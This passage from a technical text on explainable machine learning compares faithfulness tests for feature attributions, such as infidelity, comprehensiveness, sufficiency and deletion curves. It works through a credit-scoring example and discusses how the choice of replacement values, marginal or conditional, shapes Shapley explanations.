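The slopes match the drop for five of the seven sets, and the Shapley values match it for three. That doesn't settle which vector is more faithful, because the tests use different interpretations of an attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight tests into three groups by the claim they check: that attributions predict score changes, that the named features matter when disturbed, or that the named features suffice. The faithfulness estimate and the deletion curve also fit this scheme.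 In the formulas below, $\phi(R)$ is the sum of the attributions in $R$, $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked features and $N$ is the set of all features. The ranges assume that the score is a probability.

| Claim | Test | Formula | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions predict score changes | Faithfulness estimate | correlation of $\phi_i$ with $\Delta(\{i\})$ over features | −1 to 1 | Higher |
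| | Faithfulness correlation | correlation of $\phi(R)$ with $\Delta(R)$ over sets of size $n$ | −1 to 1 | Higher |
| | Infidelity | $E_R\bigl[(\phi(R)-\Delta(R))^2\bigr]$ | 0 upwards | Lower |
| Named features matter when disturbed | Comprehensiveness | $\Delta(T_k)$ | −1 to 1 | Higher |
| | Deletion curve | area under $f(x_{\setminus T_k})$ as $k$ grows | 0 to 1 | Lower |
| | PGI | $E\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert$ with noise on $T_k$ | 0 to 1 | Higher |
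| Named features suffice | Sufficiency | $\Delta(N\setminus T_k)$ | −1 to 1 | Lower |
| | Insertion curve | area under $f(x_{\setminus(N\setminus T_k)})$ as $k$ grows | 0 to 1 | Higher |
| | PGU | $E\lvert f(x)-f(x')\rvert$ with noise on $N\setminus T_k$ | 0 to 1 | Lower |

The tests in the first group use the attribution values. The others use only the ranking, so two explanations that rank the features identically always get the same score.

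### Attributions as predictions of score changes

The faithfulness estimate removes one feature at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the prediction with the attributions. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) used it to compare LIME and SHAP with the paper's own method on several public tabular datasets. For the credit applicant, the three drops are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The slopes score 1.00 because they equal the drops in this example, and the Shapley values score 0.69. With three features, a correlation is weak evidence, since about a quarter of random attribution vectors would score at least 0.69.

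Implementations differ in ways that affect the score. The AIX360 toolkit, described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), correlates the attributions with the probability that remains after the replacement and reverses the sign. This gives the same result if the tester restores each feature before removing the next. If the tester instead removes features cumulatively, from most to least important, the Shapley values score −0.69, because the probability keeps falling as less important features are removed. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines the estimate as a single correlation over all rows, with one removal set per row. An explainer could score well on that version by getting the overall size of the effects right for each row, even if it ordered the features within a row badly.

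Faithfulness correlation extends the idea to sets. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix the size $n$ of the set, draw random sets of that size, and correlate the summed attributions with the drops. In the credit example the result depends heavily on $n$:

| Size of the removed set | Shapley values | Local slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
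| 2 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

The slopes count the joint effect of debt and unsteady income twice, an error that shows up when the two features are changed together but not when they are changed one at a time. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that a sample of the possible feature sets may estimate the correlation inaccurately. A table with 20 features has 15,504 sets of five, and if the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate from 100 sets has a standard error of about 0.075. When a table has few features, it is better to test every set.

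Wrong attributions can still have a high correlation. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the score unchanged. So does adding a constant to each one, because all the sets have the same size. For example, subtracting 0.5 from each slope gives (−0.2, 0, −0.2). These values still score 1.00 on single removals, even though they imply that debt has no effect and that missed payments lower the risk of default.

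Infidelity catches both errors because it compares the actual sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a random change $I$ to the input as

$$\text{INFD}=E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

To measure infidelity, the tester draws a change, predicts its effect from the attributions, looks up the true effect and averages the squared errors. If all seven sets in the credit example are equally likely, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.013 and the slopes 0.026, which reverses their order from the single-removal test. The slopes are exact for five sets but miss by 0.3 on the other two, while the Shapley values miss by 0.15 on four. The mean absolute error is 0.086 for both, so the Shapley values do better here only because squaring penalises larger misses more.

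Neither vector is optimal here. The lowest possible infidelity over the seven sets is 0.008, and the vector that achieves it is about (0.34, 0.39, 0.19), which is neither a set of slopes nor a division of the 0.8. In general, the best vector depends on the changes the tester draws. Yeh and colleagues derived several cases:

| Changes to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
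| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to 0 | Single-feature removal effects |
| Sets of features drawn with the Shapley weights | Shapley values |
| All features moved to the baseline at once | Any vector with the right total |

In the last case, (0.80, 0, 0) gets a perfect score for the credit applicant. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the tester also reports which changes they drew. Drawing them with Shapley weights in effect decides in advance that SHAP will score best.

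The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, so the attributions must be slopes. For contributions such as SHAP values, the tester should use the sum $\phi(R)$ from the table instead. The two calculations match in the credit example only because every feature changes by 1. If debt ran from 0 to $20,000, its slope would be 0.000025 per dollar, but its Shapley value would still be 0.35. Multiplying that Shapley value by the change would predict that a probability drops by 7,000. Yeh and colleagues recommend against comparing slopes with contributions, because they capture different aspects of the classifier.

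### Disturbing the features an explanation names

Many users see only a short list of top features. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, introduced two tests for such lists. One of them, comprehensiveness, removes the listed features and measures how much the model's output drops. For the credit score, a list containing only debt ($b$) has a comprehensiveness of 0.5, and a list containing only one of the other features has 0.3.

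Both vectors rank debt first, so they receive the same comprehensiveness at $k=1$. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) also depends only on how an explanation ranks the features. It adds random noise to the top $k$ features, averages the absolute change in the score and summarises the result over several values of $k$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and $k=1$, PGI is 0.040 for the Shapley values, the slopes and even the vector (0, 100, 0).

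At $k=2$, the top two features by Shapley value are $a$ and $b$, while $a$ and $c$ tie for second place by slope. Choosing $a$ or $c$ hardly changes PGI, because a small amount of noise mostly tests slopes, and theirs are equal. The choice matters more when the features are replaced outright, which lowers the prediction by 0.8 for $a$ and $b$ together but by only 0.5 for $b$ and $c$.

With a deletion curve, the tester doesn't have to choose a single value of $k$. The tester removes the features in order of importance, records the score after each removal and computes the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1. *RISE* (2018) introduced it for images, where a sharp drop and a small area indicate a good explanation. For the credit applicant, removing features in the Shapley order $b,a,c$ lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0.1, where it stays after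 the third removal. The area is 0.33, the smallest of any order.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, ran a deletion test, which they call "selectivity", and the faithfulness estimate on 32 tabular datasets. Their software was designed for images, so they converted each row into a four-dimensional array with each feature as a pixel. They looked for low selectivity and a high faithfulness estimate, so the two scores have to be read in opposite directions.

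### Keeping only the named features

Sufficiency, the other *ERASER* test, keeps the listed features, replaces all the others and measures how much of the score is lost. Keeping only missed payments ($a$) leaves the applicant with a score of 0.4, a loss of 0.5. Keeping only debt leaves 0.3, a loss of 0.6. Missed payments are therefore the better one-feature explanation by this test, although debt was better by comprehensiveness. Much of debt's effect comes from its combination with unsteady income, so removing debt lowers the score a lot, but debt alone contributes less.

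For tabular data, sufficiency is the drop in the score when every feature not on the list is removed. If the score is additive, meaning that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are, the drops from removing the listed features and from removing the unlisted ones add up to the same total for every list. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency then rank lists of the same length identically. Their rankings of such lists can differ only where features interact.

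The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures how much the prediction changes when noise is added to every feature outside the top $k$, and it should be small. With noise of 0.1 and $k=1$, it is 0.034 for both vectors. An insertion curve starts with every feature at its replacement value and plots the score as the features are restored in order of importance, so a larger area under the curve is better. The Shapley order gives scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and an area of 0.47, but the order $a,b,c$ gives a larger area, 0.50. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows that ordering features by Shapley value is not always optimal in these tests. It is optimal when the score is an increasing function of an additive model, as in logistic regression.

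They also propose measuring the area against a straight line between the first and last scores. For an additive score, this area averages zero over random orders, but interactions between features shift the average. In the credit example, the insertion and deletion curves each lie on average 0.067 below their own lines over the six possible orders, so a random ranking seems bad at insertion and good at deletion. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area cancels the shift. Hama and colleagues prove that this difference averages zero over random orders, whatever the interactions, when both curves start at the row being explained. It also averages zero in the credit example, where the difference is 0.13 for the Shapley order and 0.10 for $a,b,c$.

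Hama and colleagues compared six explanation methods on Bangalore house prices and particle physics data, and KernelSHAP did best overall. The house price model has mostly binary inputs. It predicts a number rather than a class, so the curves also work for regression.

*CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every $k$ from 0 to $d$. These averages carry the same information as the average scores along the two curves. For example, average comprehensiveness is the original score minus the average score along the deletion curve. These two averages must rank any set of explanations of a row identically, so reporting both as separate evidence counts one result twice.

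Conti and colleagues tested their method against LIME, SHAP and DiCE on two medical tables. The method compares altered rows that change the predicted class with altered rows that don't. In the tests, they replaced removed values with the feature's mean.

| Method | Diabetes: comprehensiveness | Diabetes: sufficiency | Heart: comprehensiveness | Heart: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 | −0.13 | 1.80 | 2.21 |
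| DiCE | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.24 | 2.72 |
| SHAP | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 2.70 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.82 | 2.27 |

On Diabetes, LIME and SHAP are indistinguishable, with margins of error of about 0.13 for comprehensiveness and 0.28 for sufficiency. On Heart, LIME is clearly ahead of SHAP on both tests. But the Heart values, which reach 1.80, can't be the average changes in probability that the formula describes, because those can't exceed 1. Perhaps the code added up the changes without dividing by $d+1$, which would not affect the ranking.

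### Names that cover several tests

"Monotonicity" has at least four meanings. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, it means that adding more positive evidence raises the probability of the class. In the credit example, no feature lowers the score, so every ranking passes if an unchanged score counts as a pass. *BEExAI* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which a more important feature should also produce a larger gain. The Shapley order fails this version because adding debt first raises the score by 0.2, and adding missed payments next raises it by 0.3.

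*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) instead defines monotonicity as the rank correlation between the absolute attributions and the classifier's expected error when a feature's value is unknown. This tests whether attributions predict changes. If the unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the slopes score 1.00 and the Shapley values 0.87. *GLEAMS* (2024) calculates both local monotonicity, using values from a region around the instance, and global monotonicity, using values from the feature's whole range. As with the surrogate tests, the choice of region affects what is measured.

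*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives a fourth definition, which compares two rows. If every feature is at least as large in the second row as in the first, replacing a given set of features should lower the second row's score by at least as much as the first's. The inequality contains no attributions, so it describes only the classifier unless the explanation is used to choose which features to replace.

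"Sufficiency" also has a second meaning. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it as the extent to which two rows with the same explanation get the same prediction. Higher scores are better under this definition, whereas lower scores are better under *ERASER*'s, so anyone comparing published scores needs the formulas as well as the names.

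### Signs, ties, list length and scale

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use signed changes in the prediction, while PGI and PGU use absolute changes. The difference matters when a feature lowers the score. Suppose a classifier's score is $0.6+0.3\,\text{debt}-0.4\,\text{savings}$ and both features are 1, so the score is 0.5. The correct attributions are 0.3 and −0.4. Ranking them by magnitude puts savings first. Removing savings raises the score to 0.9, so comprehensiveness is −0.4, the worst possible result, even though the explanation is exactly right. Ranking by signed value puts debt first, and removing debt gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3.

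Measuring absolute changes avoids this problem but can't detect wrong signs. The vector (−0.3, 0.4) has both signs reversed, but ranking by magnitude still puts the same feature first, so the PGI is the same. Ranking by signed value suits tests that measure signed changes, while ranking by magnitude suits those that measure absolute changes. A test of magnitudes needs a separate check of the signs, such as the faithfulness estimate with signed drops.

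The result of a comparison can depend on $k$, the number of features each explanation names. Comprehensiveness gives the Shapley values and the slopes the same score at $k=1$, because both name the same feature, and at $k=3$, because every feature is removed. Averaging over several values of $k$ avoids having to pick one, but those values should suit the number of columns in the table. *ERASER* averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in a text. In a table with twelve columns, 1% and 5% are each less than one feature.

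Ties are common and easy to miss. Missed payments and unsteady income both have a slope of 0.3, so the top two features by slope are either $a$ and $b$, with a comprehensiveness of 0.8, or $b$ and $c$, with 0.5. The area under the deletion curve is 0.33 or 0.43, depending on which comes first. Shanklin and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule, which makes the result reproducible but can make it depend on something like column order. Averaging over the tied orders is fairer. The problem is worse with KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features. On a thirty-column table, the last two thirds of the deletion curve then depend on the tie-breaking rule. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* proposes a useful extra check for such cases, called non-sensitivity. It counts the features with a zero attribution that the classifier does use, plus those with a non-zero attribution that it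 doesn't use, so a perfect score is 0.

A correct explanation can look wrong if its attributions and the measured change in prediction are on different scales. Suppose a classifier gives the log-odds of default as $-1+4u+3w$, and an applicant has $u=w=1$. The attributions 4 and 3 are exact on the log-odds scale.

| Features removed | Drop in log-odds | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 4 | 0.12 |
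| $w$ | 3 | 0.04 |
| $u$ and $w$ | 7 | 0.73 |

The same correct explanation has an infidelity over these three sets of 0 when measured against the log-odds and about 21 when measured against the probabilities. The features also seem to interact strongly on the probability scale, because the applicant's probability of 0.998 is so close to 1 that removing either feature alone barely lowers it.

For a single row and a fixed $k$, the same list has the higher comprehensiveness whether the tester measures the drop in probability or in log-odds, because the two rise and fall together. The ranking can change once the tester averages over several rows or several values of $k$. A drop of 2 in the log-odds lowers a probability of 0.5 by 0.38 but a probability of 0.998 by only 0.013, so an average of probability drops mostly reflects the uncertain cases. A bank with a cut-off near 0.5 may want this,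 but it should choose the scale deliberately.

### Why exact scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one case in which they put two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. The credit example contains two such pairs: the faithfulness estimate against infidelity over all sets, and comprehensiveness against sufficiency. They prove the point for three tests at once, with a single classifier that has four yes/no features. Lists consist of the top two features, and infidelity uses single removals. Rescaled to probabilities, their results are:

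| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05) | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| (0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| (0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15) | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The classifier is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do with trained classifiers.

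Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight tests disagree because they fill in a shared but incomplete requirement in different ways, not because they rest on rival concepts of faithfulness or measure the same quantity imperfectly. They describe each test as a choice of which altered rows to examine, how to judge the change in score and how to combine the judgments. All eight compare an explanation with the classifier's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they define different quantities.

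Even without this framework, an explanation can be tested for accuracy only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of numbers alone doesn't make one. "Debt: 0.35" could be a prediction of what happens if the debt is removed, debt's share of the gap between the prediction and a baseline, or only a reason to rank debt first. The list "debt, missed payments" could mean that the prediction depends on these features or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the claim to test must be chosen according to how the explanation will be used.

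Choosing a test by how the explanation will be used works well for the credit applicant. Removing one feature at a time is the right test for someone who wants to know how much one wrong entry matters, and infidelity with Shapley weights is right for someone dividing the 0.8 gap among the features. But the use doesn't always determine every choice. When Shanklin and colleagues applied their method to the reasons US lenders must give for refusing credit, it supported a particular kind of baseline but left open how to treat joint effects.

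Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness tests at once. Their proof assumes that some attribution vector has the highest possible correlation with the drops in score for every collection of removal sets. No such vector exists for the credit applicant. Removing $b$ lowers the score more than removing $a$, so $b$ would need the larger attribution. But removing $b$ and $c$ lowers it less than removing $a$ and $c$, so $a$ would need the larger one. The assumption does hold for additive scores, where the removal effects and the Shapley values are the same. The theorem is correct, but it does not cover the interactions that make the choice of test difficult.

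Bad measurement can't fully explain why the tests disagree. Every score in the credit example is exact and the tests still disagree, so more samples or better software would not help there. Bad measurement may still explain some of the disagreement in other cases. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded that some of the tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

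The pessimists are still right about some failures. A test of whether attributions predict changes should not give (−0.2, 0, −0.2) a correlation of 1.00, however the user intends to use the attributions. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) manipulated comprehensiveness on text classifiers by exploiting their behaviour on inputs with words removed. On one dataset, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66 and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. Tables could have the same problem, because comprehensiveness there also depends on altered rows that the classifier may never meet in use. In *VARSHAP*'s benchmark, KernelSHAP with background data had the best average rank of eight explainers on faithfulness correlation with one set of replacement values and the worst with another.

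Specifying the claim therefore comes first, but it is not enough. If a bank wants to know the effect of correcting one entry, it can ignore a disagreement with a test based on pairs of features. A disagreement between two tests of single-entry corrections is a concern, because at least one of them must be measuring something else. It also matters that the claim is chosen before anyone sees the scores. The table lists nine tests, each with its own settings, which gives an explainer's developer plenty of chances to find one where the explainer scores best.

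## Choosing the values that replace a feature

Every drop in the credit example came from setting features to 0, which is only one of several possible replacement rules. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) report that fidelity results on tables often change when the evaluator adjusts the test's parameters, so a result may reflect the test more than the explanation. The replacement rule is one such parameter, and it determines which artificial rows the classifier scores.

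Replacement values are harder to choose when features are correlated. Suppose a table of borrowers has two columns, age and years employed. Half the borrowers are 25 and have worked for 2 years, and the other half are 60 and have worked for 35. Three classifiers agree on each borrower's risk of default, but A uses only age, B uses only years employed, and C uses both.

| Age, years employed | In the table? | A | B | C |
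|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 2 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60, 35 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 25, 35 | No (impossible) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 60, 2 | No | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last two rows are off-manifold inputs, meaning they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. That data doesn't favour any particular scores for these rows, so a bank's scores for them depend on the type of model, its settings and its random seed. But a test that replaces the 25-year-old's years employed with a random borrower's value produces the impossible row half the time. On average, this replacement leaves A's score unchanged, lowers B's by 0.2 and raises C's by 0.15.

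### The usual rules

The table shows what each rule does when a test removes the 25-year-old's years employed.

| Rule | New value | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if this entry were zero? | Zero may be meaningless, as it is for age |
| Mean | 18.5 | What if this entry were average? | The average may describe nobody |
| Gaussian noise | 2, plus or minus a little | What if this entry were slightly different? | Small noise may not change the score at all |
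| Draw from the feature's own column | 2 or 35 | What if this entry came from a random person? | Impossible combinations |
| Draw conditional on the other features | 2 | What if we didn't know this entry but knew the rest? | Hard to estimate, and hides which feature the classifier uses |
| Values from one real row | 2 or 35 | What if all the removed entries came from one other person? | They can still clash with the entries that stay |

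Zero and the mean are the same value in a pipeline that standardises its numeric columns. Replacing a feature with either constant can't change the score if the feature already has that value, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this result for comparisons with the average, since a value equal to its mean doesn't move a row away from the average. That is reasonable for explaining why an applicant's score is unusual, but not for testing whether the classifier uses the feature.

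Using the mean also causes trouble when few people have values near it. An employment history of 18.5 years would imply that the 25-year-old started work at six. If classifier B is a decision tree that splits at 10 years, the replacement lowers the score by 0.4. A tree that splits at 25 years would give each real borrower the same score as the first tree, but the replacement wouldn't change its score.

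Drawing each replacement value from its column and copying the values from a real row give different results only when the test removes several features. If the test removes age and years employed but keeps a third feature, half of the separate draws give a pair of values that no borrower in the table has, which never happens when both values are copied from one borrower. KernelSHAP copies from one background row at a time, while LIME draws each feature separately.

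A conditional draw avoids most impossible rows, but someone has to estimate the conditional distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose several ways to do so:

- Treat the table as multivariate normal and use the standard formula for the conditional mean and covariance.
- Convert each column to a normal shape, apply the same formula and convert the draws back (a Gaussian copula).
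- Weight the training rows by how closely they match the instance on the features that stay, and take values from the closest ones.

Suppose that age averages 42 and years employed averages 20, both with a standard deviation of 12, and that their correlation is 0.9. For a 25-year-old, more than 9 years employed would mean starting work before 16. If years employed is roughly normal, 82% of draws from its own column exceed 9 years. The normal formula instead gives draws with a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 5.2, which are much more realistic, but about 18% of them are negative. The copula avoids negative values because it converts the draws back to values within the observed range. The matching method worked well in Aas and colleagues' experiments when the coalition had up to about three features. With more features, few training rows match closely, and the other two methods did better.

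### Categories, counts and trees

Many classifiers need categories in one-hot form, where each category has its own column containing a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it doesn't. Patel points out that if LIME receives these as ordinary columns, it perturbs them independently and creates people with two occupations or none. With 15 equally common occupations, independent draws would give exactly one occupation 38% of the time, none 36% and more than one 26%.

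Patel instead gave the explainers one column of category codes and did the one-hot encoding inside the classifier's pipeline. LIME then redraws a whole category at once, provided the user declares the column as categorical. This also gives occupation one attribution rather than 15. The fix is only partial because LIME draws the category independently of the other columns, so it can produce a row that combines "male" with "wife".

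Category codes are labels, so averaging them can produce a value that matches no category. If 3 stands for farming and 4 for sales, 3.4 is not an occupation. A cluster centre used as background data can contain such a value. The encoding step in Patel's pipeline would turn it into a row with no occupation, so Patel used 40 real training rows instead. Replacing a code with the column's mean causes the same problem. Adding noise and rounding gives a valid code, but it favours occupations that happen to have neighbouring numbers. Replacing the code with the most common category or a value drawn from the column is safer.

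Some columns duplicate others. The Adult census table records education both as a category and as a number, so changing only one of them creates a row whose two education values contradict each other. Patel dropped the numeric column. A tester whose classifier uses both columns should replace their values together.

It makes sense to set the noise as a fraction of each column's own spread, because a standard deviation of 0.1 is negligible for income in dollars and large for a debt ratio between 0 and 1. Counts and limits need more care. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a count of missed payments almost always disappears when the tester rounds to a whole number. For an applicant with no missed payments, cutting off negative values removes half of the noise. If the score is linear, this halves the feature's prediction gap, so the feature looks half as important as one with the same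 slope whose value is in the middle of its range.

Small noise often leaves a tree model's score unchanged. Suppose a tree splits at an income of $50,000 and the applicant earns $47,000. Noise with a standard deviation of $1,000 moves the income past the split in about one draw in 700, while noise with a standard deviation of $3,000 does so in about one in six. With the smaller noise, nearly every explanation gets a prediction gap of about zero, and the test can't separate good rankings from bad ones.

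### Explaining the model or explaining the data

SHAP researchers have argued about replacement rules for years, because the rule is part of what a Shapley value means. In the usual terms, marginal replacement ignores the features that stay and conditional replacement takes them into account:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

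Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. For the 25-year-old borrower, they give these Shapley values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal: age, years employed | 0.20, 0 | 0, 0.20 | 0.30, −0.10 |
| Conditional: age, years employed | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |

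Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the right definition rather than a convenient approximation. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers the program receives. A person's age and years employed influence each other, but within the program each number is an input that helps to cause the output. Finding an input's effect therefore means setting it and leaving the others with their usual distribution, which is marginal replacement. Conditional replacement gives years employed a value of 0.10 for classifier A, although A ignores that column. Janzing and colleagues use essentially the same two-feature example to show that a non-zero conditional value doesn't imply that the function depends on the feature.

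The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. They left body mass index out of the model, but it still received credit under conditional replacement because it is correlated with the features the model uses.

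The case for conditional replacement starts with the other row of the table, where C's attribution of −0.10 for years employed depends on two combinations of age and years employed that no borrower in the data has. If $u$ is the score for (25, 35) and $w$ the score for (60, 2), the marginal Shapley value of age is $0.1+(u-w)/4$, which can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.35 without changing any real borrower's score. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal replacement queries the model in regions where it was not trained and may behave wildly. Conditional Shapley values are the same for any two models that agree on the data.

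Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In normal rows all the features moved together, and in outliers the first five moved the opposite way. A model trained to detect outliers was 100% accurate, and a correct explanation of an outlier had to rank those five features highest. Marginal Shapley values ranked them incorrectly for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation created new outliers by combining parts of different rows. This is close to the worst case for marginal replacement, because the model is trained to detect such rows.

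Aas and colleagues also report large errors from marginal replacement, measured against conditional Shapley values, which they defined as the true ones. In a simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, every conditional method beat standard KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that marginal replacement estimates conditional values badly, which Janzing and colleagues would accept, but it can't show which values a user should want.

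Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model", while a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease needs one that is "true to the data". For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's features to the mean in order of their Shapley values. Ordering by marginal Shapley values lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than ordering by conditional ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log-odds drop when the feature is set to the mean.

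In the second case, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the model was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they spread the credit across the group. Marginal values did about as well when the model spread its coefficients across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

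*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as still open. Marginal replacement seems the better default for testing whether an explanation matches a classifier, since conditional values can't distinguish A from B. Conditional replacement is more useful for learning what information the predictions reflect, rather than which columns the classifier uses. Frye and colleagues compared two neural networks that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people in a census table. They had trained one of the networks not to depend on the sex column. That network's average marginal value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both networks because other columns carried much of the same information. A regulator might want to know both that the network didn't depend on the sex column and that its predictions still reflected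 information related to sex.

A test of an explainer's accuracy should use the same replacement rule as the explainer. Removing years employed conditionally doesn't change B's score, because the missing value can be inferred from age. A tester who compared that result with B's correct marginal attribution of 0.20 would wrongly conclude that the attribution was inaccurate.

### Scores for people who can't exist

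A classifier can behave differently on artificial rows than on real ones, so explanations built on artificial rows can misdescribe it. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) show how this happens in a random forest. They generated 200 rows with two features that had a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on the first feature, plus some noise. The forest's predictions depended on the first feature where there were data, but on both features in the regions without data, where one feature was high and the other low.

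A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf. A leaf that covers an empty corner must also extend to where there are training rows, so in some trees the average comes from rows that match the query on the first feature, and in others from rows that match it on the second. Shuffling the second feature's column puts many rows in those corners, which makes an irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks had a different problem. Across 100 networks trained on such data, predictions varied much more in the corners than near the data.

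In a larger simulation with ten features, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true effect, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch studied importance averaged over a whole table, but a local test that draws replacement values from a column also creates combinations that don't occur in the data. They give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling creates pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose conditional replacement or knockoffs, which are synthetic columns that imitate the correlations in the original data.

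The shuffled test correctly detects that the forest responds to the second feature in the corners, but it is misleading about how the forest behaves on the rows where anyone would use it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to replacement values that create unfamiliar inputs. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, while its predictions on unfamiliar inputs depend largely on design choices and the random seed. They think the more common objection, that nobody can tell whether a score fell because the classifier lost information or because the input was unfamiliar, is weaker. For a single trained model, they reply, the prediction changed because the features changed, and making the altered input familiar would have required training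 a different model.

A simple check is to train the classifier several times with different seeds and compare how much its scores vary on real rows and on rows with replaced values. If they vary much more on the rows with replaced values, the test is partly measuring the effect of the seed.

Hase and colleagues solve this by including altered inputs in training. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label but most of its features replaced at random. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing words. A bank could do the same with tabular data, but only before it put the classifier into use. Retraining later would produce a new classifier, and the explanations would no longer describe the one that had made the decisions.

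### Retraining after removal

Another response to the off-manifold problem is to remove the features from the training data as well. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Compute attributions for every row of the training and test sets.
2. In each row, replace the top-ranked share of the features, such as 30%, with a fixed value such as the mean.
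3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeat with other seeds and other shares.

A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR for images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

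They also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 numeric features, four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

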